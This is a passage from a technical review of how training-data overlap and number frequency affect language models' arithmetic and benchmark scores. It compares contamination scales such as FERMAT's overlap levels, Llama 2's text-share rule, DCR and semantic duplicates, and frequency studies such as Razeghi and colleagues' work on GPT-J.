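The decline from 45.8% to 9.4% is harder to interpret, because some of it may have existed before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, FLAN-large got about 3% of the whole test right. It scored 11.8% on the original problems and 0.1% on the same problems with random whole numbers up to 1,000. The problems therefore differed greatly in difficulty before the model had trained on any overlapping problems from the teachers' templates. Sivakumar and Moosavi report the five levels only for fine-tuned models. Testing each model on the same five groups before fine-tuning would show how much of the decline was already there. Number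 size is an obvious possible cause, since small whole numbers recur so often in the training data that problems containing them rarely fall in the bottom two levels.

### Exact compared with All Numbers

Sivakumar and Moosavi describe accuracy at Exact and All Numbers as similar. They infer that seeing the numbers in training plays an important role, because the model then has a correct encoding for them. At both levels, some training expression contained all the item's numbers, and training included thousands of examples of every operation. Only at Exact did training also combine those numbers using the same operation. A training question about 23 + 18 does not contain 414, the product of 23 and 18, so a model that relied on stored products should do much better on 23 × 18 if it had trained on that problem.

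Accuracy is higher at Exact than at All Numbers by 8.2 percentage points for FLAN-large, 8.6 for FLAN-base, 7.0 for T5-base, 5.1 for BART-base and 1.3 for NT5. "Similar" seems too strong for most of these differences. If the misprint also went into the chart, it may have contributed to the impression of similarity, because 261 correct answers out of 882 would put T5-base only about three points lower at All Numbers than at Exact.

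It is hard to tell whether the gap is more than chance. The 95% confidence interval for FLAN-large's gap, 2.5 to 13.9 points, excludes zero, but it assumes that the items are independent, and they are variants of 1,111 problems. For example, the euro question keeps the same calculation when its numbers are written as words, gain one or two decimal zeros, or are swapped. If the original is Exact, those four variants should be too, so the 445 Exact items may come from only about a hundred problems.

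The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each problem and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on them. With five items per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large and FLAN-large's interval just reaches zero. The real correlation could easily be higher. All five models show a gap in the same direction, but they answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be.

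Either way, the gap adds little to the overall score. If the two groups are otherwise equally hard, an advantage of 8.2 points on 445 items accounts for about 37 of FLAN-large's 4,055 correct answers. This suggests that memorizing particular calculations from the fine-tuning questions made hardly any difference to the model's performance.

The claim that familiar numbers help is less well supported. Sivakumar and Moosavi illustrate it with a training question in which Stacey has 89 sheets of paper and prints 30 letters, and a test question in which 30 of 89 beavers go for a swim. The answer to both is 89 − 30. The beaver question is therefore Exact under the paper's definitions, so it can't show that familiar numbers help without a matching operation.

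The idea of a correct encoding also needs explaining, because the models in this experiment read numbers one digit at a time. They read 89 as an 8 and a 9, with no separate token for 89 whose meaning they could learn. Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?*, suggest that familiarity could still matter, because a model has to combine the digits into a number itself, and many numbers are too rare in pretraining for it to learn to do this accurately. Practice with 89 might therefore help, but it would presumably also help with 88 and 98, which the five levels treat as entirely different numbers.

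### Why most Exact items still fail

Even at the highest level of overlap, FLAN-large got 54% of the items wrong. Sivakumar and Moosavi attribute this to language. A question can signal addition with "another" or with "increases", and a model trained on one may not recognise the other. Moosavi's slides list inferring the underlying equation as a separate skill from understanding numbers and performing operations. A model might have stored 25 × 5 = 125 and still divide 25 by 5 when given the euro question. Sivakumar and Moosavi's further experiment supports this explanation, since more varied templates raised FLAN-base's accuracy on most kinds of item.

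It also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the benefit of repeated copies of a test disappeared once they reworded the problems. FERMAT's fine-tuning ran for up to 100 passes through the training questions, stopping early if progress stalled, so a model may have read the same calculation dozens of times. However, Exact items are all rewordings, so a stored answer helps only if the model recalls it when given the new wording.

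Accuracy also depends on how the numbers are written. After fine-tuning, FLAN-large solved 28.8% of the original problems, but only 8.9% when the numbers were written as words. It scored 18.9% on the version with numbers in the thousands, and zero when those numbers had commas, as in 5,000. Using words or commas doesn't change the expression, so presumably it doesn't change the overlap level either. Some Exact items must therefore combine a familiar calculation with a number format that the model handled poorly.

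Unfamiliar wording cannot be the whole explanation, though. Sivakumar and Moosavi also tested Bhāskara, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it further. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of mathematics datasets that included 46.9% of FERMAT's original problems. It answered 23.2% of the original problems correctly. Even if all its correct answers were to problems it had trained on, it failed on more than half of those problems. FLAN-XL, a model of similar size, scored 22.9%.

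## Other scales of overlap: answers, shared text and meaning

Sivakumar and Moosavi's five levels ignore the answer to a problem and the words around its numbers. Other researchers have built scales based on these features, mostly for tests that involve no arithmetic. The scales can disagree about whether a model has seen an item, such as this word problem, whose answer is 414: "The seats in the main hall of the old town theatre are in 23 rows of 18. How many seats does the hall have?"

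### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied three tests of general knowledge, with questions such as who voiced a character in a film. Each test comes with its own training questions. They sorted the test questions into three classes:

- **Question overlap:** a training question asks the same thing, perhaps in other words, and has the same answer.
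- **Answer overlap only:** no training question asks the same thing, but at least one has the same answer.
- **No overlap:** the answer does not occur among the training answers.

A program can compare answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, but a person is needed to recognise paraphrased questions. Three annotators therefore checked 1,000 questions from each test against up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Depending on the test, 58% to 72% of the answers also appeared in the training data, and 28% to 34% of the questions repeated a training question. Most of the repeats differed from the original by only a word or two.

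On Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries, a version of the model BART that answers from memory got 67.6% of the questions repeated from the training data right. It got 10.2% right when only the answer had appeared in training, and 0.8% when neither the question nor the answer had. Lewis and colleagues also wrote a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question. It scored 26.7% on the whole test and BART scored 26.5%, so BART's overall score was not evidence that it could do more than recall.

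"Answer overlap only" is a much weaker clue in arithmetic. Any training question with the answer 414, even 400 + 14, would put the theatre problem in that class. Additions of two two-digit numbers have only 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. If training contained a random 2,000 of the 8,100 ordered pairs, more than 99% of the remaining sums would have an answer that appears in training, so nearly all of them would fall in this class whether or not the model could add.

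### New combinations of familiar parts

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, used the same three tests but split each question into parts: the question word, the verb, any named people or things, and other details. "Who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" has the parts "who", "got" and "first Nobel Prize in Physics". If S is the set of parts in a test question, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets for the training questions, the classes are:

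- **Overlap:** S ⊆ Sᵢ for some training question i, so a single training question contains every part.
- **New combination:** S ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ for some group of training questions, but no single one contains every part.
- **New entity:** S includes a named person or thing that no training question mentions.

A program did the first sorting, and four annotators checked the results. A question about when the next episode of *Scandal* comes out is a new combination, because the training data contains the same question about another series.

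T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that answers from memory, scored 81.5% on overlapping questions in Natural Questions, 17.5% on new combinations and 12.6% on new entities. Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, scored 78.9%, 40.0% and 47.7% on the same three classes. New combinations were harder than new entities for Fusion-in-Decoder but easier for T5-11B, so these classes of training-data overlap don't form a fixed order of difficulty.

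Liu and colleagues suspected that T5-11B was taking answers from similar training questions, because 63.2% of its answers to new combinations also occurred in training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since even a perfect model would often give answers that occur in the training data. By Lewis and colleagues' figures, about 46% of the correct answers to non-repeated questions in that test also occur there.

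If the parts of the theatre problem are 23, 18 and multiplication, training on 23 + 6 and 18 × 5 makes it a new combination of parts already seen. Under the five levels, each training expression is compared with the problem separately, so the problem would be classed as Number and Operation because of 18 × 5 alone. If parts are pooled across expressions, a few thousand short problems are enough to cover every two-digit number and all four operations, and no two-digit problem can then contain a new part. Treating the parts as a set also ignores their order, which matters in subtraction and division.

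### The share of an item's text

Developers have usually checked for contamination by looking for runs of words that a test item shares with the training text. The GPT-3 researchers flagged an item if it shared even one long enough run. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, instead measured how much of the item such runs covered.

Under its rule, a token is contaminated if it belongs to a run of more than 10 tokens that also occurs in the training data. The two versions of the run may differ in up to four places, but not within the first 10 tokens or at the end. The share of contaminated tokens then decides the item's class:

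| Class | Share of tokens contaminated |
|---|---|
| Clean | less than 20% |
| Not clean | 20% or more |
| Not dirty | less than 80% |
| Dirty | 80% or more |

The classes overlap, so an item with a share of 50% is both "not clean" and "not dirty". Meta treated a benchmark score as inflated only if the average score in all four classes differed from what chance would produce. Two benchmarks met that condition. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, the largest Llama 2 model got 80.0% of the clean items right and 92.2% of the dirty ones. On the humanities part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it got 62.2% and 85.8%. Passages that people copy around the web may well be easier, which could explain some of the difference.

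For arithmetic, the rule fails in both directions. Suppose the training text contains the theatre problem with 19 in place of 18. The two versions share 23 of their 24 words, so the test item counts as dirty, but a model that recalled the training answer, 437, would be wrong. Now suppose the training text instead contains a question about a baker who fills 18 trays with 23 rolls each. The theatre problem counts as clean because it shares no long run of text with this question, although the answer to both is 414. A few digits determine the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a measure of shared text gives them no more weight than "the" or "of". An item as short as 2 + 3 = 5 cannot contain a run of more than 10 tokens, so it counts as clean however often it occurs in training.

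Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four rules of this general kind on 13 benchmarks and seven models. They reasoned that a good rule should flag the items that actually helped the model, so they measured the gain under each rule as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean items. No model had a significant gain on GSM8K or MATH under the three rules that add up all the shared fragments. Under the fourth rule, which counts only the longest fragment, four models had a significant gain on GSM8K and three on MATH.

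Adding up matching fragments works badly because word problems are full of stock phrases. Singh and colleagues give the example "a mosaic with chips of", which can match a web page unrelated to the problem. Their case for using only the longest matching fragment is fairly good, but they chose the cut-off for each model and benchmark that made the gain stand out most, so a few of the gains may be due to chance. The longest fragment can also leave out the number that matters most in the problem.

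Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared word frequencies in a whole training corpus with those in a whole benchmark. They found that closer agreement went with higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks. This comparison can help rank training corpora, but because it doesn't grade single items, it can't show whether a corpus contained 23 × 18.

### Four levels, from related reading to the answer key

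Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, whose title stands for Data Contamination Risk, grade contamination by how much of the test reached the model:

1. **Semantic:** material that is close in meaning to the test items, in different words.
2. **Information:** facts about the benchmark, such as how often each answer is the correct one.
3. **Data:** the test questions without their answers.
4. **Label:** the test questions with their answers.

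The information level has no counterpart on the other scales. A student who hears that most answers in a multiple-choice exam are C can gain marks without having seen any of the questions.

Xu and colleagues measured how each level affects scores by giving nine models further pretraining on text contaminated at one level at a time. For GSM8K, the semantic-level text included basic mathematics books, and the information-level text consisted of papers that cite the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% before this training, and 63.7%, 64.3%, 73.6% and 77.1% after training at each of the four levels, in order.

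The experiment did not follow the scale's definitions, so the rise is not clear support for the scale. For the data level, the researchers used GSM8K's separate training problems, with answers, instead of test questions without answers. The 73.6% score therefore reflects practice on similar problems, which raised the score by 14 points, while training on the test items and their answers raised it by 18. A smaller model, InstructLM-1.3B, scored higher after training on the practice problems (13.7%) than after training on the test itself (12.1%). Xu and colleagues suggest that the small models learned from the greater variety of examples, since there are over five times as many training problems as test problems.

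They also propose a way to correct scores when nobody can search the training data. The tester questions the model about the benchmark, asks it to complete test items, and combines the results into a factor between 0 and 1:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − factor)

On GSM8K, this correction cuts Qwen2.5-72B's score from 64.3% to 21.9% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 50.7% to 37.0%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic than the smaller one. Familiarity with the general subject counts towards the factor, so the correction probably penalises models for knowing the subject as well as for having seen the test.

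### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

The baker question shows that a test problem can recur in training data in almost entirely different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* defines a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares the underlying method or logic of a test item, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Training on such items is called "soft contamination."

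The researchers looked for them in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its earlier training data:

1. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each test item, the researchers ranked the training texts by the similarity of their lists and took 100 from the top 0.1%.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each one was a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it had flagged.

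Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a programming competition site. MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, had none. The best standard decontamination method the researchers tried would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and none would have removed as much as 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

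The true counts could be higher, because the search covered little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates that the researchers had identified by hand. But the rule is also loose, since the second judge was told to accept a training problem that gives important insight into a major part of the test problem. The 100% figure for MBPP is not very surprising, because its problems are things many programmers have had to do, such as flattening a nested list.

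The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Some models trained on exact copies of the questions and others on semantic duplicates the researchers had generated. Both kinds came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. For MuSR and the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, the table shows the kind of semantic duplicate that raised accuracy most on the duplicated half.

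| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: duplicated half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: duplicated half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by over 20 points on both halves, so the model can't simply have been recalling particular mysteries. It had learned something about how these mysteries work, or how Claude solves them. Training on texts that were only close to MuSR items in the embedding made little difference. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, as one would expect from recall. Semantic duplicates seem to have helped both halves, but each MBPP figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on the other half could be chance. The ZebraLogic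 results are harder to use, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles.

The title's "shallow generalization" means improvement on the rest of a benchmark without improvement on related ones. The evidence for the lack of improvement on related benchmarks is thin. A model trained on MuSR duplicates stayed at about 28% accuracy on another set of detective puzzles, but guessing gives about 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard for it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

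A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate per item. After ten passes, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unduplicated half than a model trained on ordinary data alone, partly because the other model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Two Qwen models showed gaps of 9.9 and 11.4 points. The duplication rate came from easy programming tasks and is probably too high for murder mysteries, which had no natural duplicates.

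None of these benchmarks tests arithmetic, where the definition becomes very broad. A page that teaches long multiplication would be a semantic duplicate of every multiplication problem, since learning the method is enough to solve them all.

### One problem on six scales

The table classes the theatre problem, 23 × 18 = 414, under four different assumptions about what training contained:

- **Near copy:** the same text with 19 in place of 18, and the answer 437.
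- **Baker:** 18 trays of 23 rolls, and the answer 414.
- **Candles:** a shop has 400 candles and buys 14 more, and the answer is 414.
- **Separate sums:** 23 + 6 = 29 and 18 × 5 = 90.

Some scales need adapting. For the scale of familiar parts, we count numbers as entities and ignore the story. For the DCR levels, we treat the near copy as similar enough to count as a test question.

| Scale | Near copy | Baker | Candles | Separate sums |
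|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels | Number and Operation | Exact | no level fits | Number and Operation |
| Questions and answers | No overlap | Answer overlap only | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
| Familiar parts | New entity | Overlap | New entity | New combination |
| Share of text | Dirty | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| DCR levels | Data | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic |
| Semantic duplicates | Duplicate | Duplicate | Not a duplicate | Probably not a duplicate |

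The near copy has the most overlap of the four by share of text but none by questions and answers. The candles question counts as much as the baker question by questions and answers, though it involves neither of the numbers and no multiplication. Only the baker question contains the fact that 23 × 18 = 414, and the theatre problem counts as clean under the text-share rule.

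## How often the numbers were seen

GPT-J-6B, the open model that Razeghi and colleagues tested, answers 24 × 18 correctly but gives 462 for 23 × 18 instead of 414. All three operands occur millions of times in its training text, so a scale that only separates seen numbers from unseen ones would put both problems in the same category. But 24 occurs more often than 23, perhaps because a day has 24 hours. Across many second operands, the model's average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23.

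The study exists in two versions, both from 2022. The early version combined 100 first operands, all below 100, with second operands from 1 to 50, giving 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. The conference version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), used numbers from 0 to 99 for both operands. The larger second operands made the test harder, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

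### From a count to a performance gap

GPT-J-6B was trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in it. Their counts of 23 near 18 or near 414 include every place where 23 appears within five words of the other number, before or after it.

They then compared accuracy at the two ends of the frequency range. If Ω is the set of terms (single numbers or pairs) with their counts and accuracies, the performance gap is

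Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω above 90%) − Acc(Ω below 10%)

where the first group is the most frequent tenth of the terms and the second is the least frequent tenth. For the count of a single operand, the procedure is:

1. Count how often each of the 100 first operands occurs in the Pile.
2. Have the model multiply each one by the numbers from 1 to 50, with five random choices of solved examples in the prompt, and average its accuracy.
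3. Rank the 100 operands by their counts.
4. Subtract the average accuracy for the ten rarest from the average for the ten most common.

All the operands, even the "rare" ones, are among the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile, because the researchers wanted numbers that the model should have learned well.

### Multiplication, addition and a hidden operation

The table gives the early version's results for GPT-J-6B with two solved examples in the prompt. In the hidden-operation tasks, the question has the form "What is 23 # 18?", and the model has to work out from the examples whether # means "times" or "plus". Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points.

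| Task | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by pair of operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Hidden multiplication | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Hidden addition | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |

In multiplication, the model's accuracy was 77.6 points higher with the ten most common operands than with the ten rarest, so it got at least 77.6% right with the common ones and at most 22.4% with the rare ones. The overall accuracy of 35.9% doesn't represent either group. The gap was much smaller in addition, but the model still made noticeably more errors with rarer numbers.

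Overall accuracy limits how large the gap can be. If a model gets only 3.1% of the problems right, accuracy in the most frequent tenth is 31% even if all the correct answers fall there, so the gap can't exceed 31 points. In general, the gap can't exceed ten times the accuracy. It also can't exceed ten times the error rate, which limits the gap when a model gets nearly everything right.

This limit matters for how to read one of the study's findings. The gap usually grew as the prompt included more examples, which Razeghi and colleagues took as a further sign that patterns in the training text were guiding the answers. When the number of examples rose from 2 to 16, the gap by first operand in hidden multiplication grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points. But accuracy also rose, from 3.1% to 11.0%, which raised the limit from 31 points to 100. As a share of the limit, the gap hardly changed. The limit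 probably also partly explains why two smaller models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, had smaller gaps, since they got fewer answers right.

### Converting units of time

The researchers also asked for conversions such as "What is 24 hours in minutes?", expecting them to be easier because the multiplier is always the same. For these problems, frequency means how often the number and the starting unit, such as "24" and "hours", occur within five words of each other.

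| Conversion | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
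| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Each conversion has at most 100 test items, so a tenth of them is ten items or fewer, which makes any single gap unreliable. For weeks to days, the gap was 70.6 points with 8 examples and 22.1 with 16, although accuracy barely changed.

Converting decades to years is the exception. Its gap was 38.8 points with two examples, 2.9 with four and zero with eight, when accuracy was 99.6%. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model could generalise because the task only requires adding a zero to the number. They also acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task. At 99.6% accuracy the gap could not have exceeded 4 points, so the zero gap is little more than evidence that the model had mastered the task. The result does show that uneven frequencies need not lead to uneven accuracy when the rule is easy enough.

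### Taking out the problems the model may have memorised

A large gap could arise because the model recalls whole problems. If 24 is common, then 24 × 18 = 432 is probably common too, and the model may have stored more products of 24 than of 23. To test this in the conference version, Razeghi and colleagues first checked that accuracy was higher on problems whose three numbers, such as 24, 18 and 432, often occur close together. On that basis, they treated every set of three numbers with average accuracy above 85% as memorised and removed those problems. Accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on the count of a single operand and on the count of the pair.

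The effect therefore can't come entirely from products that the model reliably recalls. The test is fairly demanding, because it removes the problems the model did best on. Many of these would have had frequent numbers, so removing them should have shrunk the effect. However, the test selects problems by accuracy, not by searching the training text. It would have kept a product that the model recalled with only some prompts, and removed one that the model calculated correctly every time.

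Razeghi and colleagues conclude that searching the training data for whole problems, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, is not enough when accuracy depends on how often single numbers appear there. They recommend reporting the performance gap alongside a model's score, and suggest that a gap of zero may be necessary for a claim of reasoning but is probably not sufficient.

The argument against relying on whole-problem searches is sound. The proposal to require a zero gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers is more doubtful, because people who know long multiplication also make more mistakes with some numbers than with others, and this doesn't mean they can't multiply.

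Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim either, and say that common and rare numbers may still differ in other ways. One obvious difference is size. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a study that changes the numbers in word problems, assumes that larger numbers are rarer in training. To test for causation, Razeghi and colleagues call for causal inference methods and experiments that intervene during training.

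### Whether the model recognises the number

Another objection is that the model might be able to multiply but represent rarer numbers poorly. Razeghi and colleagues reply that reasoning with numbers requires recognising them, so a model that fails to recognise them still lacks the skill. They also doubt that recognition was the problem, since even the rarest operands appeared millions of times in the model's training data.

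The reply about prerequisites depends partly on definitions. It leaves open whether the fault lies in the calculation or in its inputs, which a developer would fix differently. The results for decades and years somewhat support their doubt, since the model could easily turn 23 into 230. But copying the digits and adding a zero may not require information about how large 23 is.

Work on newer models makes the recognition question easier to test. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined open models with a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. They trained a small program, called a probe, to read a number's value from the model's internal representation of its token. For nearly every model, the probe was almost always right on numbers it had not been trained on.

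In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted the representations of those four numbers to fit the pattern of the others, errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Across the models, the share of addition errors that involved a misread number ranged from about 1% to 41%. Poor recognition therefore causes mistakes in some models, but rarity can't be the only reason numbers are misread, because 0 and 4 are among the most common numbers.

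### Pairs that occur together more than chance predicts

In multiplication, the gap by pair of operands (79.3 points) was only slightly larger than the gap by first operand (77.6). This is expected because two common numbers, such as 10 and 20, will often appear within five words of each other by chance. A raw pair count therefore can't show whether the pairing itself matters.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

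PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of passages that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. A PMI of 0 means the terms occur together as often as their separate frequencies predict. With logarithms to base 2, each additional point doubles how often they occur together relative to that prediction. The table uses invented counts for a collection of one million short passages.

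| Pair | Passages with each number | Together by chance | Together in fact | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 20,000 and 15,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 2 |
| 24 and 7 | 5,000 and 8,000 | 40 | 640 | 4 |
| 23 and 18 | 4,000 and 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 20 appear together most often, but 24 and 7 have the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), appearing together 16 times as often as chance predicts. This is probably because of the phrase "24/7", which has nothing to do with multiplication. PMI corrects for how common each number is, but neither it nor the raw count takes the operation into account.

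The clearest evidence that pairing matters, apart from how often each item appears, comes from images. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) tested CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to captions. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing something else alongside the object CLIP had to name. For each pair, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words in CLIP's training captions, which measures how much more often the words appear together than their separate frequencies would predict. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8).

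Unusual pairs might have produced worse generated pictures, so Qu and Xie also pasted small images of other things into ordinary photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs reduced that gap to 1 point but barely helped with the generated pictures, so the model had not learned to handle unusual pairs in general. Naming an object next to an unexpected one is a very different task from multiplying 23 by 18, and the arithmetic results would need the same correction to show whether pairs of operands behave similarly.

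### Common digits in wrong answers

Frequency can also affect the digits a model writes. In many real-world datasets, numbers start with small digits more often than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. Under this law, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in the pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo 2.

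They then built a test of seven kinds of numerical problem in which every digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. The six open models they tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, instead of the correct 10%. The skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer. This suggests that a model produces common digits when its calculation gives no clear result. If so, calculation and digit frequency could both contribute to the same answer.

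Shao and colleagues traced most of the preference to a small set of neurons in the later layers. Disabling some of them reduced the skew and corrected some wrong answers, so these neurons cause part of the problem. It is less certain that the training text made them that way, because the researchers counted OLMo 2's corpus but tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

### Tracing errors in written reasoning

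Models now often write out their working before they answer, so an error can start in any step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to trace such errors to frequencies in training text. For each token that a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 wrote, they took the 20 candidates that the model had rated most likely and compared the model's ranking with three frequency rankings:

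- how often each candidate follows the words just before it
- how often it occurs with the most influential words in the question
- how often it occurs with the most influential words in the answer so far

A score near 1 means that the model's predictions closely followed the frequencies in the training text. In one example, the model was asked to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score for the words just before the 5 was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier part of the answer and 0.03 for the question. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the model seems to have reproduced it instead of counting.

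On GSM8K word problems, the words just before the error had the highest of the three scores for 67% of wrong tokens. This is limited evidence, because one of the three must be highest every time, even when all are low. On the original problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, presumably because following familiar phrases and equations often leads to the right answer. On altered problems with less common numbers, incorrect steps had the higher scores.

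A better test is whether the scores can locate a mistake. Within faulty steps on the word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. This is a real advantage, but wrong tokens in arithmetic are presumably mostly numbers, so the comparison would overstate it if numbers generally score higher than words. The counts also came from Dolma 1.7, which is not the corpus that Shao and colleagues identify as OLMo 2's.

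In the same study, accuracy fell from 82.0% on the original word problems to 25.6% on the altered ones. The alterations make the numbers less common but also make the calculation harder, so the fall cannot be attributed to rarity alone. One alteration multiplies each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and adds another, so that 15 might become 13 × 15 + 17 = 212. Others turn whole numbers into decimals or write them in base 2.

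### Changing the frequencies

Changing the training text and training again directly tests whether frequency causes a difference in accuracy. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* for questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained small models (163 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with a small share of correct comparisons.

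Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever name they had seen more often. Next they favoured a position in the question, such as the name that came first. If the training data contained enough correct comparisons, they then learned to choose the right answer. When the researchers evened out how often the names occurred, the early preference for common names became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. With the natural distribution, the preference faded but never disappeared, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

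The same early preference appeared in OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, which trained only on ordinary text. At the first available checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine in which the smaller value is correct. The more common name is usually wrong in those comparisons, so partial knowledge of the answers does not fully explain the model's choices.

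This is good evidence that frequency can cause errors, with two reservations. First, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing texts with evenly distributed names also changes what the texts are about. Second, favoring one of two names in the question is a different error from failing to multiply 23 by 18, where the question doesn't contain the answer.

Two other studies changed the training data. Kim and colleagues filtered each of two corpora, keeping only documents that brought its word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks, and trained every model on the same number of tokens. In one corpus, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each stricter filter, while average accuracy on four others showed no trend. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) described a more targeted method, in which they edited documents where particular terms occur together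 and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Their results for facts and gender bias support a link between co-occurrence and model behaviour, but the documents they found and edited did not fully account for what the models could do.

Neither experiment covers arithmetic. Researchers could adapt Nadkarni and colleagues' method to arithmetic by replacing 23 with another number wherever it occurs near 18 or 414, retraining the model, and checking whether accuracy falls more on 23 × 18 than on 24 × 18.

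### Whether the effect has shrunk

For short additions, the accuracy gap between the most and least frequently seen tenths of numbers has shrunk because newer models make so few errors. Kadlčík and colleagues had open models add every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 499, without examples in the prompt. The gap can't exceed ten times a model's overall error rate, so their results limit how large it can be.

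| Model | Error rate on addition | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 11.2 points |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 2.4 points |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | close to zero |

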